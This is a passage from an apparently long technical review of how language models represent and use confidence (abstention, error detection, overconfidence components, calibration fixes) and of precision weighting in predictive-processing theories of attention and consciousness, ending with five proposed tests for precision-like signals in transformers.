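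In another regression, with a tuned penalty, the newline's state explained about 75% by itself. The state at the last token before the answer, which the model uses to produce the answer's first token, explained only about 20%. Interventions at that token also left the ratings unchanged. One would expect them to change the ratings if the model read its confidence from the state that produced the answer.

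These results count against the simplest first-order account, but a subtler version could still be true. The six summaries describe only the answer the model wrote. They don't show whether the remaining probability went to other wordings of that answer or to different answers, a distinction that semantic entropy captures. The 38% also comes from a layer above those where the model moves information from the newline to the final colon, so it measures what the state contains without showing that the model uses it.

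It is also unclear whether the model computes this signal every time it answers a question. The confidence prompt began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, and this could itself have led the model to assess the answer. A stronger test would look for the signal after the model answers a question without that introduction.

### Using confidence to abstain

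A stored signal could affect how a model describes its answers without affecting what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether confidence influences the decision to answer at all. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers and ran four phases:

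1. The models chose among the four answers and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer, after rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions.
2. The models could now choose "5" to abstain, and the prompt encouraged them to do so if no answer was clearly correct.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it made this choice.
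4. The prompt told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was right on 69% of those it answered, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how closely Wikipedia text matched it.

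The researchers described the decision with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C)}}, \qquad C_{50} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_C}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence from the first phase and $C_{50}$ is the level at which the model abstains half the time. With an adjustment for difficulty, $C_{50}$ was about 77% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemma. The supplement also gives coefficients for GPT-4o without this adjustment, which imply a threshold of 56%. These coefficients are probably a misprint, because GPT-4o's average confidence should be close to its accuracy of 64%, and with a threshold of 56% it would have abstained on fewer than half of the questions.

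The threshold for answering is gradual. Ten more points of confidence made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to abstain. Abstention rates varied widely between models, from 27% to 82% across the four that the researchers analysed. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time.

### What the steering changed

Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Between the low-confidence and high-confidence extremes, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. Steering therefore changed how often Gemma abstained much more than how well it chose which questions to skip.

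The vector could have changed the model's confidence, or it could have changed the policy that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. It attributed 67% of the effect to shifted confidence and 26% to a changed policy. The measure of shifted confidence was

$$M = \Delta \max_i C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

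where $C_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $C_{\text{abstain}}$ is the probability of option 5, and $\Delta$ is the change from the run without steering.

Both this measure and the steering vector depend on the abstain option, which makes the result hard to interpret. To build the vector, the researchers ranked questions by the margin between the best answer and the abstain option, then subtracted the average hidden state for small margins from the average for large ones. The abstain option had an average probability of 0.12 in the large-margin group and 0.27 in the small-margin group. The vector may therefore push the model directly towards or away from abstaining, without changing its confidence in any of the answers.

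The mediation analysis would count such a push as shifted confidence. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25. Suppose an intervention doubles $e^{z}$ for the abstain option, where $z$ is its logit, and changes nothing else. After the softmax, the abstain option's probability rises to 0.40 and the best answer's falls to about 0.30, so the model now abstains. $M$ is then about −0.22, even though the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another have not changed.

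$M$ also nearly defines the outcome. Gemma chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than the most probable of the other options. Adding $M$ to the original margin gives the margin after steering, and the sign of that margin determines whether Gemma abstains. We should therefore expect $M$ to account for most of the effect, whatever the vector did.

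Some other results support the confidence interpretation. Steering worked best around layer 31 of 62, so the vector probably does more than adjust the final logits. Confidence from the first phase, which had no abstain option to contaminate it, also predicted abstention in all four models, but that evidence is correlational. Researchers could combine the strengths of the two tests by building the vector from first-phase hidden states and applying it in the second phase. They could also check whether steering changes how evenly probability is spread among the four answers.

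### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the instructed threshold rose, and its confidence still mattered. The fitted model gives the instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time, in percent and ignoring a small effect of difficulty:

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

When GPT-4o was 80% confident in an answer, it switched from answering to abstaining at an instructed confidence threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched at 80%. GPT-4o took both its confidence and the instruction into account, but was far too cautious.

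Gemma rarely abstained when given the same instruction. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and chose one that led Gemma to abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%. So a model may have a usable confidence signal but apply it only when the prompt is worded the right way.

In a separate run, Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its first-phase answers in words. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but adding them to the token probabilities improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. The researchers take this as a sign that a second-order evaluation contributes to the decision, though they say it is not proof.

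The same result could occur if token probabilities and verbal ratings were two noisy readings of a single confidence signal. Two imprecise thermometers in one room, for example, give a better estimate of its temperature together than either does alone. Wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability provide a better test of whether the two measures reflect separate signals.

### Detecting and correcting errors

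In a follow-up from April 2026, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked whether the signal at the newline also helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity, $d'$, was 1.67, where zero would mean it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Its first attempts were 75.5% accurate, so at these endorsement rates about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

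The researchers then compared how well different signals predicted whether the model would endorse an answer. The AUROCs in this table measure agreement with the model's verdict, not with the truth.

| Signal | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.668 | 0.481 |
| Log-probability with stated confidence | 0.832 | – |
| Stated confidence alone | – | 0.737 |
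| Probe on the newline's hidden state, layer 30 | 0.986 | 0.958 |

Among wrong answers, token log-probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance. The model's stated confidence did help predict this, and the hidden state at the newline nearly revealed the verdict before the model had read the request for one. These results are the best evidence in the three studies for a second-order signal, although average log-probability is again only one summary of the process that produced the answer.

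Predicting which errors the model can correct was harder. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which new answers would be right, with AUROCs of 0.524 and 0.531. A combination of the model's outputs scored 0.475, and the newline probe scored 0.614.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline contains information about whether the model has the knowledge to find a better answer. The effect in Gemma is small, but the probe did better in other tests. In Qwen 2.5 7B it scored 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the model's outputs. It scored 0.813 to 0.858 when Gemma judged wrong answers that the researchers supplied, and 0.862 on MNLI, where the model labels how two sentences relate. However, MNLI has only three labels, so once the model rejects one, a probe could do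 well by predicting which of the other two the model will choose.

A model may be able to correct its answer without assessing what it knows. Its second answer could be the runner-up from the first attempt, which will sometimes be right. If so, the probe may partly detect the strength of that runner-up, which is part of the process that produced the first answer.

Patching provided causal evidence for error detection. In a sample of 1,000 questions, replacing the answer tokens with averages reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Yet replacing only the newline's state with an average had no effect, apparently because the last answer token carries much of the same information. At layer 27, replacing that token with an average left $d'$ at 0.82, while replacing both tokens reduced it to 0.31. These experiments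 measured only detection. The evidence about correction comes from probes, so it does not show that the model uses this information when it revises an answer.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

Even if a model evaluates its answer well, later components could distort the confidence it states. *Wired for Overconfidence* looked for such components in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. It replaced a wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and traced which components accounted for the change in the rating. It kept only cases in which confidence fell sharply after the replacement, meaning the models had been more confident in their own wrong answers than in the correct ones.

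A control experiment in Qwen2.5 3B tested whether the components respond to correctness by measuring the gap between the average logits for high and low ratings. Replacing the model's original answer with the correct one reduced this gap by 8.5 on average. A plausible wrong answer reduced it by 7.7, and unrelated words of similar length reduced it by 8.7. The components therefore seem to favour the model's original answer, whether or not it was right. They do not behave like a second-order evaluation of how well a question and an answer fit together.

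This finding does not directly contradict the results from Gemma. The two models here are about a ninth of Gemma's size, and the analysis selected cases of extreme overconfidence and traced what components write at the last token of the prompt. A model could store a useful evaluation after its answer and still have later components that push most ratings up. Nobody has yet tested both mechanisms in the same model.

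The paper then estimated an overconfidence direction for each of the ten most important components and subtracted a multiple of it from that component's output. The table shows the expected calibration error at the best multiple tested.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 3B, before | Qwen2.5 3B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
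| NQ Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

Calibration improved in every case, and in a check on PopQA with the larger Qwen2.5 7B, calibration error similarly fell from 0.647 to 0.068. The most impressive figure was for Llama on PopQA, where raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it also penalises ratings that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If calibration improves and the Brier score gets worse, the ratings have probably become less informative about individual answers.

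Simple corrections to the output can also calibrate a model better than the intervention does. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on labelled examples, reached a calibration error of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. The paper presents its intervention mainly as evidence about the mechanism and does not claim it is the best way to calibrate a model.

### Certainty as the default

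Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in Qwen3 4B, using short logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a stamp is in one of three cases, and the text rules out either two of them, which settles the question, or only one, which does not. When the text left the question open, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time if it answered in words and 27% of the time if it could answer "I don't know". If it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a rating of 5 80% of the time.

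Some transcoder features respond to certainty or uncertainty and also influence the words the model chooses. Certainty seemed to be the default, supported by many features that are active whether the model is certain or uncertain. A small group of uncertainty features can override it. Suppressing 20 of these reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, while suppressing 20 certainty features changed nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku works the other way round, declining to answer by default.

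Boosting the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers given in words. It also raised accuracy on the open puzzles from 72.7% to 82.7% when the model could abstain, so hedging and abstaining appear to share part of their mechanism. The boost corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings, because the model already gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases. Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on puzzles the model had got wrong, so the results do not show how often the boost would make it hedge when it should be certain.

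### Attention heads behind confident errors

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce overconfidence in the token probabilities themselves. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions, and grouped each model's answers by whether they were right and whether their probability was at least 0.5. For each group, they trained a gate on every attention head that multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Training the gates once with a penalty for keeping heads and once with a reward showed which heads the model needed to reproduce its answers.

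They then listed the heads that supported confident wrong answers and the heads that did not help with confident right ones. They switched off the six to eight heads with the strongest scores on this list for every question. This required no retraining and no knowledge of which new answers were wrong.

The baseline was temperature scaling, which uses one fitted temperature for every question. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, Mistral 7B had a calibration error of 0.038 with the heads switched off and 0.060 with temperature scaling. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the errors were 0.049 and 0.057, respectively. Some differences were too small to mean much, such as Gemma 2 9B's 0.060 compared with 0.066 on MMLU, where the temperature-scaling result had a spread of 0.017 across runs. Accuracy on these two benchmarks changed by less than three percentage points in all three models.

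When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that supported confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did about as much damage. Most of the heads behind confident errors therefore also seem to be necessary for correct answers, which fits Teplica and colleagues' finding that a model's answers and its uncertainty depend largely on the same circuits.

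## What precision weighting is and why theories of consciousness use it

According to predictive processing theories, the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it received, to correct its beliefs. How much an error changes a belief depends on the error's precision, the inverse of its variance. Some researchers use this weighting to explain attention and parts of consciousness. Whether confidence signals in language models do anything similar depends on what precision is supposed to do.

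### Weighting evidence by its precision

Suppose someone expects the temperature outside to be 10 degrees, and a thermometer reads 14. Write $m$ for the expectation, $x$ for the reading, and $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_x$ for their precisions. If both have independent, normally distributed errors, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible temperature $\theta$:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\left[\lambda_m(\theta-m)^2+\lambda_x(x-\theta)^2\right]\right)$$

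The best estimate is the value of $\theta$ that makes the sum in square brackets smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda_m(\theta-m)=\lambda_x(x-\theta)$, so

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda_m m+\lambda_x x}{\lambda_m+\lambda_x}$$

The estimate is an average of the expectation and the thermometer reading, weighted by their precisions. If the expectation is 10 degrees with a precision of 1, and the thermometer reads 14 degrees with a precision of 3, the estimate is 13 degrees. If the thermometer's precision is 1/3, the same reading gives an estimate of 11 degrees.

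One can rewrite the formula as a correction to the expectation:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\lambda_x}{\lambda_m+\lambda_x}\,(x-m)$$

The prediction error, $x-m$, is 4 degrees in both cases. Its weight is 3/4 with the good thermometer and 1/4 with the poor one. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares this weight to the Kalman gain, which engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

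The new belief has a precision of $\lambda_m+\lambda_x$, so even an imprecise reading makes it a little more certain. The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. Halving both leaves the estimate at 13 but widens the range of plausible temperatures around it, much as a higher sampling temperature flattens a language model's output distribution.

High precision doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Attention in the predictive mind* (Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole, 2017) describes two instruments that both show the correct voltage, one of which is known to fluctuate less. The steadier instrument should leave a rational observer with a narrower range of plausible voltages. But a steady instrument could also read two volts too high every time. The formula assumes there is no such bias, so it would still give this instrument a great deal of influence.

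### Estimating precision

A brain would have to estimate the precision of its signals, because the signals don't include it. *Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (2023) proposes that areas of the cortex predict both their input and the precision of those predictions. They would then learn from both the ordinary prediction error and a second-order error, which is the mismatch between the estimated precision and the actual one.

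The normal distribution shows how this could work in a simple case. For a prediction error $e$ with an estimated precision $\lambda$, the log-probability changes with $\lambda$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(e)}{\partial \lambda} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-e^2\right)$$

Here $1/\lambda$ is the expected squared error, and $e^2$ is the observed squared error. If errors are repeatedly larger than expected, the estimate of precision should fall. In the example with the good thermometer, the difference between reading and expectation should have a variance of $1+1/3$, or a typical size of about 1.15 degrees. The actual difference of 4 degrees is about 3.5 times as large, which suggests that at least one of the two precisions was too high.

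*Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* distinguishes sensory noise from volatility, meaning unpredictable change in the world itself. Noise is a reason to give new readings less weight, while volatility is a reason to give them more, because old beliefs go out of date faster. If a thermometer reading differs greatly from what was predicted, either could be the cause, but a run of errors in the same direction is better evidence that the weather has changed than that the thermometer is noisy.

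### Attention as expected precision

In *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy* (2010), Feldman and Friston argue that attention is the process of inferring precision. They simulated Michael Posner's cueing task, in which a cue shows where a target will probably appear and people respond faster when the cue is right. In their model, the cue changes how precise the brain expects signals from each location to be. The simulation reproduced the bias towards the cued location, competition between stimuli, and a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

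Ransom and Fazelpour describe the steps in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*. Through repeated trials, a person learns that an arrow pointing to the bottom right usually precedes an object there. When the arrow appears, the person's brain assigns a higher probability to an object appearing in that corner. It also amplifies prediction errors from that corner, which is called raising their gain. The object then changes the person's beliefs sooner because they partly expected it and because its signal has more influence.

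Expected precision should also depend on circumstances. Vision usually locates things more precisely than hearing, which helps explain why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. In fog or darkness, hearing may be the better guide. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark (2016) describes the brain's predictions as shaped at every level by changing estimates of its own uncertainty, so the weighting would apply to abstract beliefs as well as to the senses.

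The philosopher Jakob Hohwy makes the strongest claim in his 2013 book *The Predictive Mind*, where he writes that "attention is nothing but precision optimization in hierarchical inference". On this view, attention gives noisy signals less influence. Even a brain with unlimited processing capacity should do this, so limited capacity is not the reason attention exists.

The evidence from brain recordings is mixed. The theory predicts weaker responses to expected stimuli if precision stays the same. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* reports that many studies found these weaker responses, but others did not.

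### Precision over actions

Active inference extends predictive processing to action. It holds that a system can reduce prediction error by acting on the world as well as by changing its beliefs. The system compares *policies*, or possible courses of action, by their expected free energy $G$. This score is lower for policies that should bring about preferred outcomes or provide useful information. The probability of choosing policy $u$ is

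$$P(u)=\frac{e^{-\gamma G_u}}{\sum_v e^{-\gamma G_v}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the policy precision. Mathematically, it is an inverse temperature. Suppose two policies have scores of 1 and 2. With $\gamma=1$, the system chooses the better policy with a probability of 0.73. With $\gamma=3$, the probability rises to 0.95, and with $\gamma=1/3$ it falls to 0.58. The better policy remains the favourite throughout.

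Sensory precision applies to a particular source and affects the system's beliefs, whereas policy precision applies equally to all the options and affects how decisively the system acts on scores it has already computed. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of the field, notes that theorists link the two to different neurotransmitter systems.

The word "attention" is similarly ambiguous. *A World Unto Itself* distinguishes precision weighting from epistemic value, which is how much an action would reduce uncertainty. For example, someone who turns towards a sound is choosing what evidence to collect, and precision determines how much that evidence counts.

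### What theories of consciousness do with precision

A theory of conscious access has to explain why people can report or reason about only a small part of the information their brains process. *Attention and Conscious Perception in the Hypothesis Testing Brain* (Hohwy, 2012) reviews conscious perception and attention together within predictive coding. In Hohwy's account, people experience the hypothesis that best predicts their sensory input, and precision determines which prediction errors have enough influence to change that hypothesis.

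Precision weighting offers an explanation of inattentional blindness. In a well-known experiment, people who counted passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla costume. The gorilla should have caused a large prediction error. Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* that the theory can accommodate this result if the counting task gives black objects an extremely low precision, so that even a large error has almost no effect.

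*Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* (Olawole-Scott and Yon, 2023) provides more direct evidence. In three experiments, people judged the motion of visual stimuli after learning to expect strong or weak signals. When they expected strong signals, they were more confident and the stimuli looked more vivid, but their judgements were no more accurate. Expectations about precision can therefore mislead people, and they seem to influence how an experience feels as well as what people conclude.

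Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, give precision a larger role. They propose three conditions for consciousness. The system must simulate a model of the world. Inferences must compete to enter that model, and those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty win. The resulting beliefs must feed back throughout the system, so that the world model contains the knowledge that it exists. They call this last condition epistemic depth.

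Their formal version includes a *hyper-model*, which represents and controls the precision weighting in every layer of the hierarchy. It can increase the weighting in one layer while reducing it in another. Because the hyper-model also represents the weights, the system has information about how it is processing its input and can use that information elsewhere. Laukkonen and colleagues apply the theory to meditation and psychedelic states, in which people's perception and sense of self can change a great deal while their surroundings stay the same.

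Other theories in this family give action more weight. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023) treats attention as a hidden form of action and identifies conscious processing by its contribution to selecting actions.

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents that state in a suitable way. Activity in sensory areas can come from the outside world, imagination or random noise. According to one higher-order theory, perceptual reality monitoring, a separate mechanism judges which of these the activity came from, and a perception becomes conscious when this mechanism judges it to be a reliable reflection of the world.

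In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues included this mechanism in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a report that derives 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. The relevant indicator, which comes from higher-order theories, is monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. The report lists predictive coding separately. A 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by many of the same researchers uses the same method.

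The separation makes sense because a system can weight signals without monitoring them, or the reverse. A Kalman filter gives noisy measurements less influence but has no further representation labeling them as noise. A fault detector can label a measurement as unreliable while the rest of the system keeps using it. Another of the 2023 indicators addresses this second case by requiring, among other things, a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with the monitor's output.

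Precision weighting alone is also too common to be a plausible criterion for consciousness. Navigation systems use it when their Kalman filters combine satellite signals with motion-sensor data, and few people think these systems are conscious. The theories above therefore treat precision weighting as one component among several.

### Attention that precision may not explain

Ransom and colleagues argue that precision cannot explain voluntary attention. They cite a 1975 experiment by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen, who showed people two overlapping films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. People could easily follow either film and switch whenever they liked. Neither film was clearer than the other, and nothing on the screen changed when a person switched. If attention followed expected precision, nothing would have caused it to move.

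A defender of Hohwy's theory could reply that expectations of precision can be self-fulfilling, because increasing the gain on a signal raises it above the background noise and so makes it more precise. A person might then attend to the ball game by predicting that its signal will become more precise and acting to make the prediction true. Ransom and colleagues answer that the same prediction would also be true of the hand game, so it cannot explain why the person chose one film over the other.

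Defenders could also describe goals as beliefs about one's own behaviour. Someone who believes that they seek shelter when it rains will reduce prediction error by finding shelter. But for the films, the belief would have to be something like "I attend to whatever I decide to attend to", and Ransom and colleagues point out that this assumes the decision it is meant to explain.

Ransom and Fazelpour raise a related problem about searching for lost keys. If the brain amplifies errors in the hypothesis "this is my key ring", everything that is *not* a key ring produces a large error and should attract attention. Clark suggested in 2013 that weighting works at several levels. The brain first amplifies signals for the object's distinctive features, then provisionally detects the object and amplifies signals from its location. Ransom and Fazelpour reply that provisional detection faces the same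 difficulty. They add that attention also depends on emotion and the possible harm from missing something. A faint rustle that might be a snake deserves attention, even if it is unreliable evidence, because missing a snake could be disastrous.

These objections are strong against the claim that attention is nothing but precision optimisation, but much weaker against precision weighting itself. Ransom and colleagues accept that the theory explains many other cases of attention. Their objections show that a signal can gain influence because it is relevant to a goal, as well as because it is reliable. Finding that a system attends more to some input therefore doesn't show that the system estimates the input to be reliable.

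### Can appeals to precision be falsified?

According to basic predictive coding, an expected stimulus should cause a smaller response in the brain than an unexpected one, because it produces less error. Researchers sometimes find a larger response instead. Defenders of the theory can then say that the brain gave the expected stimulus a higher precision, which amplified the small error. If precision can take any value, the theory can fit a larger response, a smaller one or no difference.

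Bowman and colleagues take this worry seriously but argue that precision leaves other traces. In their simulation, a neuron's membrane potential $V$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\rho\, I_{\text{net}}, \qquad \rho=\tau+(1-\tau)\left(1-e^{-\lambda}\right)$$

where $I_{\text{net}}$ is the net current, $\lambda$ is the precision and $\tau$ is a basic level of responsiveness between 0 and 1. With no precision, $\rho$ equals $\tau$. As precision grows, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the neuron responds faster. Higher precision therefore makes the response larger, but it also makes it start earlier and raises its frequency. If the response were larger only because more neurons took part, its timing would stay the same. A larger response to an expected stimulus without the change in timing would count against the precision explanation.

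This makes the theory testable as long as precision affects neurons in roughly the way the simulation assumes. Someone who proposed a different mechanism could avoid the prediction about timing. Researchers would leave less room for such adjustments if they measured or manipulated reliability independently, for example by adding a known amount of noise to the stimulus. Researchers studying language models likewise need to decide how reliable a source is before they look for a signal that matches its reliability.

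### When transformer attention is a Bayesian average

Transformer attention weights tokens by how well their keys match a query, a measure closer to relevance than to reliability. A confidently stated falsehood in a prompt can match a query perfectly. Training could lead a model to encode reliability in its keys, but the attention formula doesn't require it.

Attention weights also sum to one, so they don't reflect the total amount of evidence. Leaving position aside, a head's output would stay the same if every token it could attend to appeared twice. The precisions of independent sources, by contrast, add up, so two independent thermometers that both read 14 should move a person further from their expectation of 10 than one would.

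There are nonetheless conditions under which attention computes exactly what Bayes' rule recommends. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, imagines that one hidden source $j$ among the earlier tokens produced the query $q$, by taking its key $k_j$ and adding normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Before seeing the query, each source has a prior probability $\pi_j$. Bayes' rule then gives

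$$P(j\mid q)=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log \pi_j\right)$$

This equals ordinary attention if $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and the last two terms add up to the same number for every source. That happens when the prior is proportional to $e^{\|k_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, so that longer keys have higher priors and keys of the same length have equal priors. With 64 entries per key, $\sigma^2$ is 8, and a key of length 5 has about 1.75 times the prior of a key of length 4. If each value vector is also the average content that its source would supply, the head's output is the posterior mean, which is the estimate of that content with the lowest expected squared error.

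The variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every source, so this model represents uncertainty about which source is relevant but has no separate estimate of how noisy each one is. The prior could favour sources that have been reliable, and key length could store this preference. But Chedid's norm-dependent prior is the one needed to make the two formulas agree, so the proof does not show that trained models use key length this way.

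A posterior mean doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Suppose two equally likely sources supply the values −1 and 1, and a later layer squares its input. Averaging the values before squaring gives 0, but averaging their squares gives 1. Chedid notes that ordinary transformers average values before processing them further, whereas Bayesian prediction would average the predictions made from each value.

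### A layer with explicit precision

Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, built a layer that does estimate a precision for every token. It belongs to a family of designs that replace attention over all earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates at each step. In this layer, the summary is a belief with a mean $\mu_t$ and a precision $\lambda_t$. For one entry of the summary, the update is

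$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{a^2+p\,\lambda_{t-1}}+k_t^2\Lambda_t, \qquad \mu_t=a\left(1-\frac{k_t^2\Lambda_t}{\lambda_t}\right)\mu_{t-1}+\frac{k_t\Lambda_t v_t}{\lambda_t}$$

The layer computes the new evidence $v_t$, its precision $\Lambda_t$ and the key $k_t$ from its input. The decay $a$ and the process noise $p$, which corresponds to volatility, are fixed after training. With $a=k_t=1$ and $p=0$, the update is the same as the thermometer formula. A belief of 10 with precision 1 and evidence of 14 with precision 3 then give a new belief of 13. With $p=1$, the old belief's precision falls to one half before the evidence arrives, and the new belief is about 13.4.

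Shaj and colleagues trained language models with 45 and 180 million parameters. The larger one averaged 42.8% on eight tests of common sense, compared with 42.2% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. A transformer in which they replaced only the last attention layer averaged 45.0%. On LAMBADA, which they describe as a clean copying task, the pure Kalman model scored 22.4% and the transformer scored 28.8%.

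Setting the process noise to zero in a small version of the model reduced accuracy by 14.9 percentage points on a task that required copying selected tokens, but hardly changed accuracy on memorisation. Without process noise, precision keeps accumulating and the layer gives too much weight to its earlier estimates.

The layer's equations are right for precision weighting, but they don't guarantee that its learned precisions measure reliability. The layer learns them by predicting text, so it could assign high precision to whatever helps it predict. In the copying task, the belief's variance generally fell as evidence accumulated but spiked at tokens relevant to the copy, which Shaj and colleagues interpret as moments when the input is especially informative. The spikes are a little odd, because new evidence can only add precision in the formula. Variance can rise only if a token adds less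 precision than the belief has lost since the previous step. Shaj and colleagues do not claim that the uncertainty is calibrated. Each layer passes only the mean to the next, so later layers do not receive the precision directly.

### Five tests for precision weighting

These theories and designs suggest five tests for whether a signal inside a language model works like sensory precision. The tests combine the ideas above and are not an established standard.

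A simple prompt can illustrate all five. It contains a forecast of 10 degrees, readings of 14 from thermometer A and 6 from thermometer B, and each thermometer's record of past errors. The task is to estimate the most likely temperature. If the forecast and B have a precision of 1 and A has a precision of 3, the best estimate is 11.6. If A's precision falls to one third, the estimate falls to about 8.9.

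1. **The signal tracks reliability.** It should change when the prompt gives thermometer A a worse record, even though A still reads 14. A signal that responds only to the familiarity of a name or the relevance of a sentence would fail.
2. **It is specific to a source.** Making A less reliable should change the signal for A and leave the signal for B roughly as it was. A single measure of how uncertain the model is overall would fail.
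3. **It scales that source's influence.** Changing the signal for A during a run, without changing the prompt, should move the estimate towards or away from 14. A signal that a probe can read but that leaves the estimate unchanged would fail.
4. **It acts before the conclusion forms.** The signal should affect how the model combines the forecast and the readings. A change that leaves the estimate at 11.6 and makes the model state it less confidently is closer to policy precision.
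5. **It adjusts to context.** Suppose the prompt adds that A is accurate only in dry weather. The signal for A should then be lower on a rainy day than on a dry one, with the same reading and the same past record. A fixed preference for one kind of source would fail, even if that source is usually the better one.

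## How far these mechanisms resemble precision weighting

None of the mechanisms found so far passes all five tests for precision weighting. In principle, a component in an earlier layer could add a vector with a large norm to one token's residual stream, so that the next normalisation step shrinks everything else stored there. The last row of the table covers this possibility.

| Mechanism | Tracks reliability | Specific to a source | Scales that source's influence | Acts before the conclusion | Adjusts to context |
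|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons | Not shown | No | No | No | Partly |
| Token frequency neurons and the fixed bias | Not shown | No | Only all context against word frequency | No | Not shown |
| Semantic entropy probes | Partly | No | Not shown | Not shown | Partly |
| Entity-recognition features | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not shown |
| Stored confidence signals | Partly | Only the model's own answer | Not shown | After the answer, before the decision to give it | Not shown |
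| Long vectors in earlier layers | Not shown | Possible | Possible | Yes | Not shown |

A "no" in the table is based on what the mechanism is or where it sits in the network. "Not shown" means the evidence is missing, so a better experiment could change the entry.

### Entropy neurons as policy precision

Entropy neurons have a good claim to resemble the precision that active inference assigns to policies. When such a neuron multiplies the final divisor by $T$, the probability of token $i$ becomes

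$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The softmax with temperature $T$ has the same form as active inference's formula for choosing a policy, with $1/T$ in place of the policy precision $\gamma$ and the logit $z_i$ in place of $-G_i$. Doubling $T$ is therefore equivalent to halving $\gamma$. In active inference, the system keeps re-estimating $\gamma$, and a model with entropy neurons similarly computes $T$ afresh for every token. Choosing a token is also a kind of action, because it is how the model affects anything outside itself.

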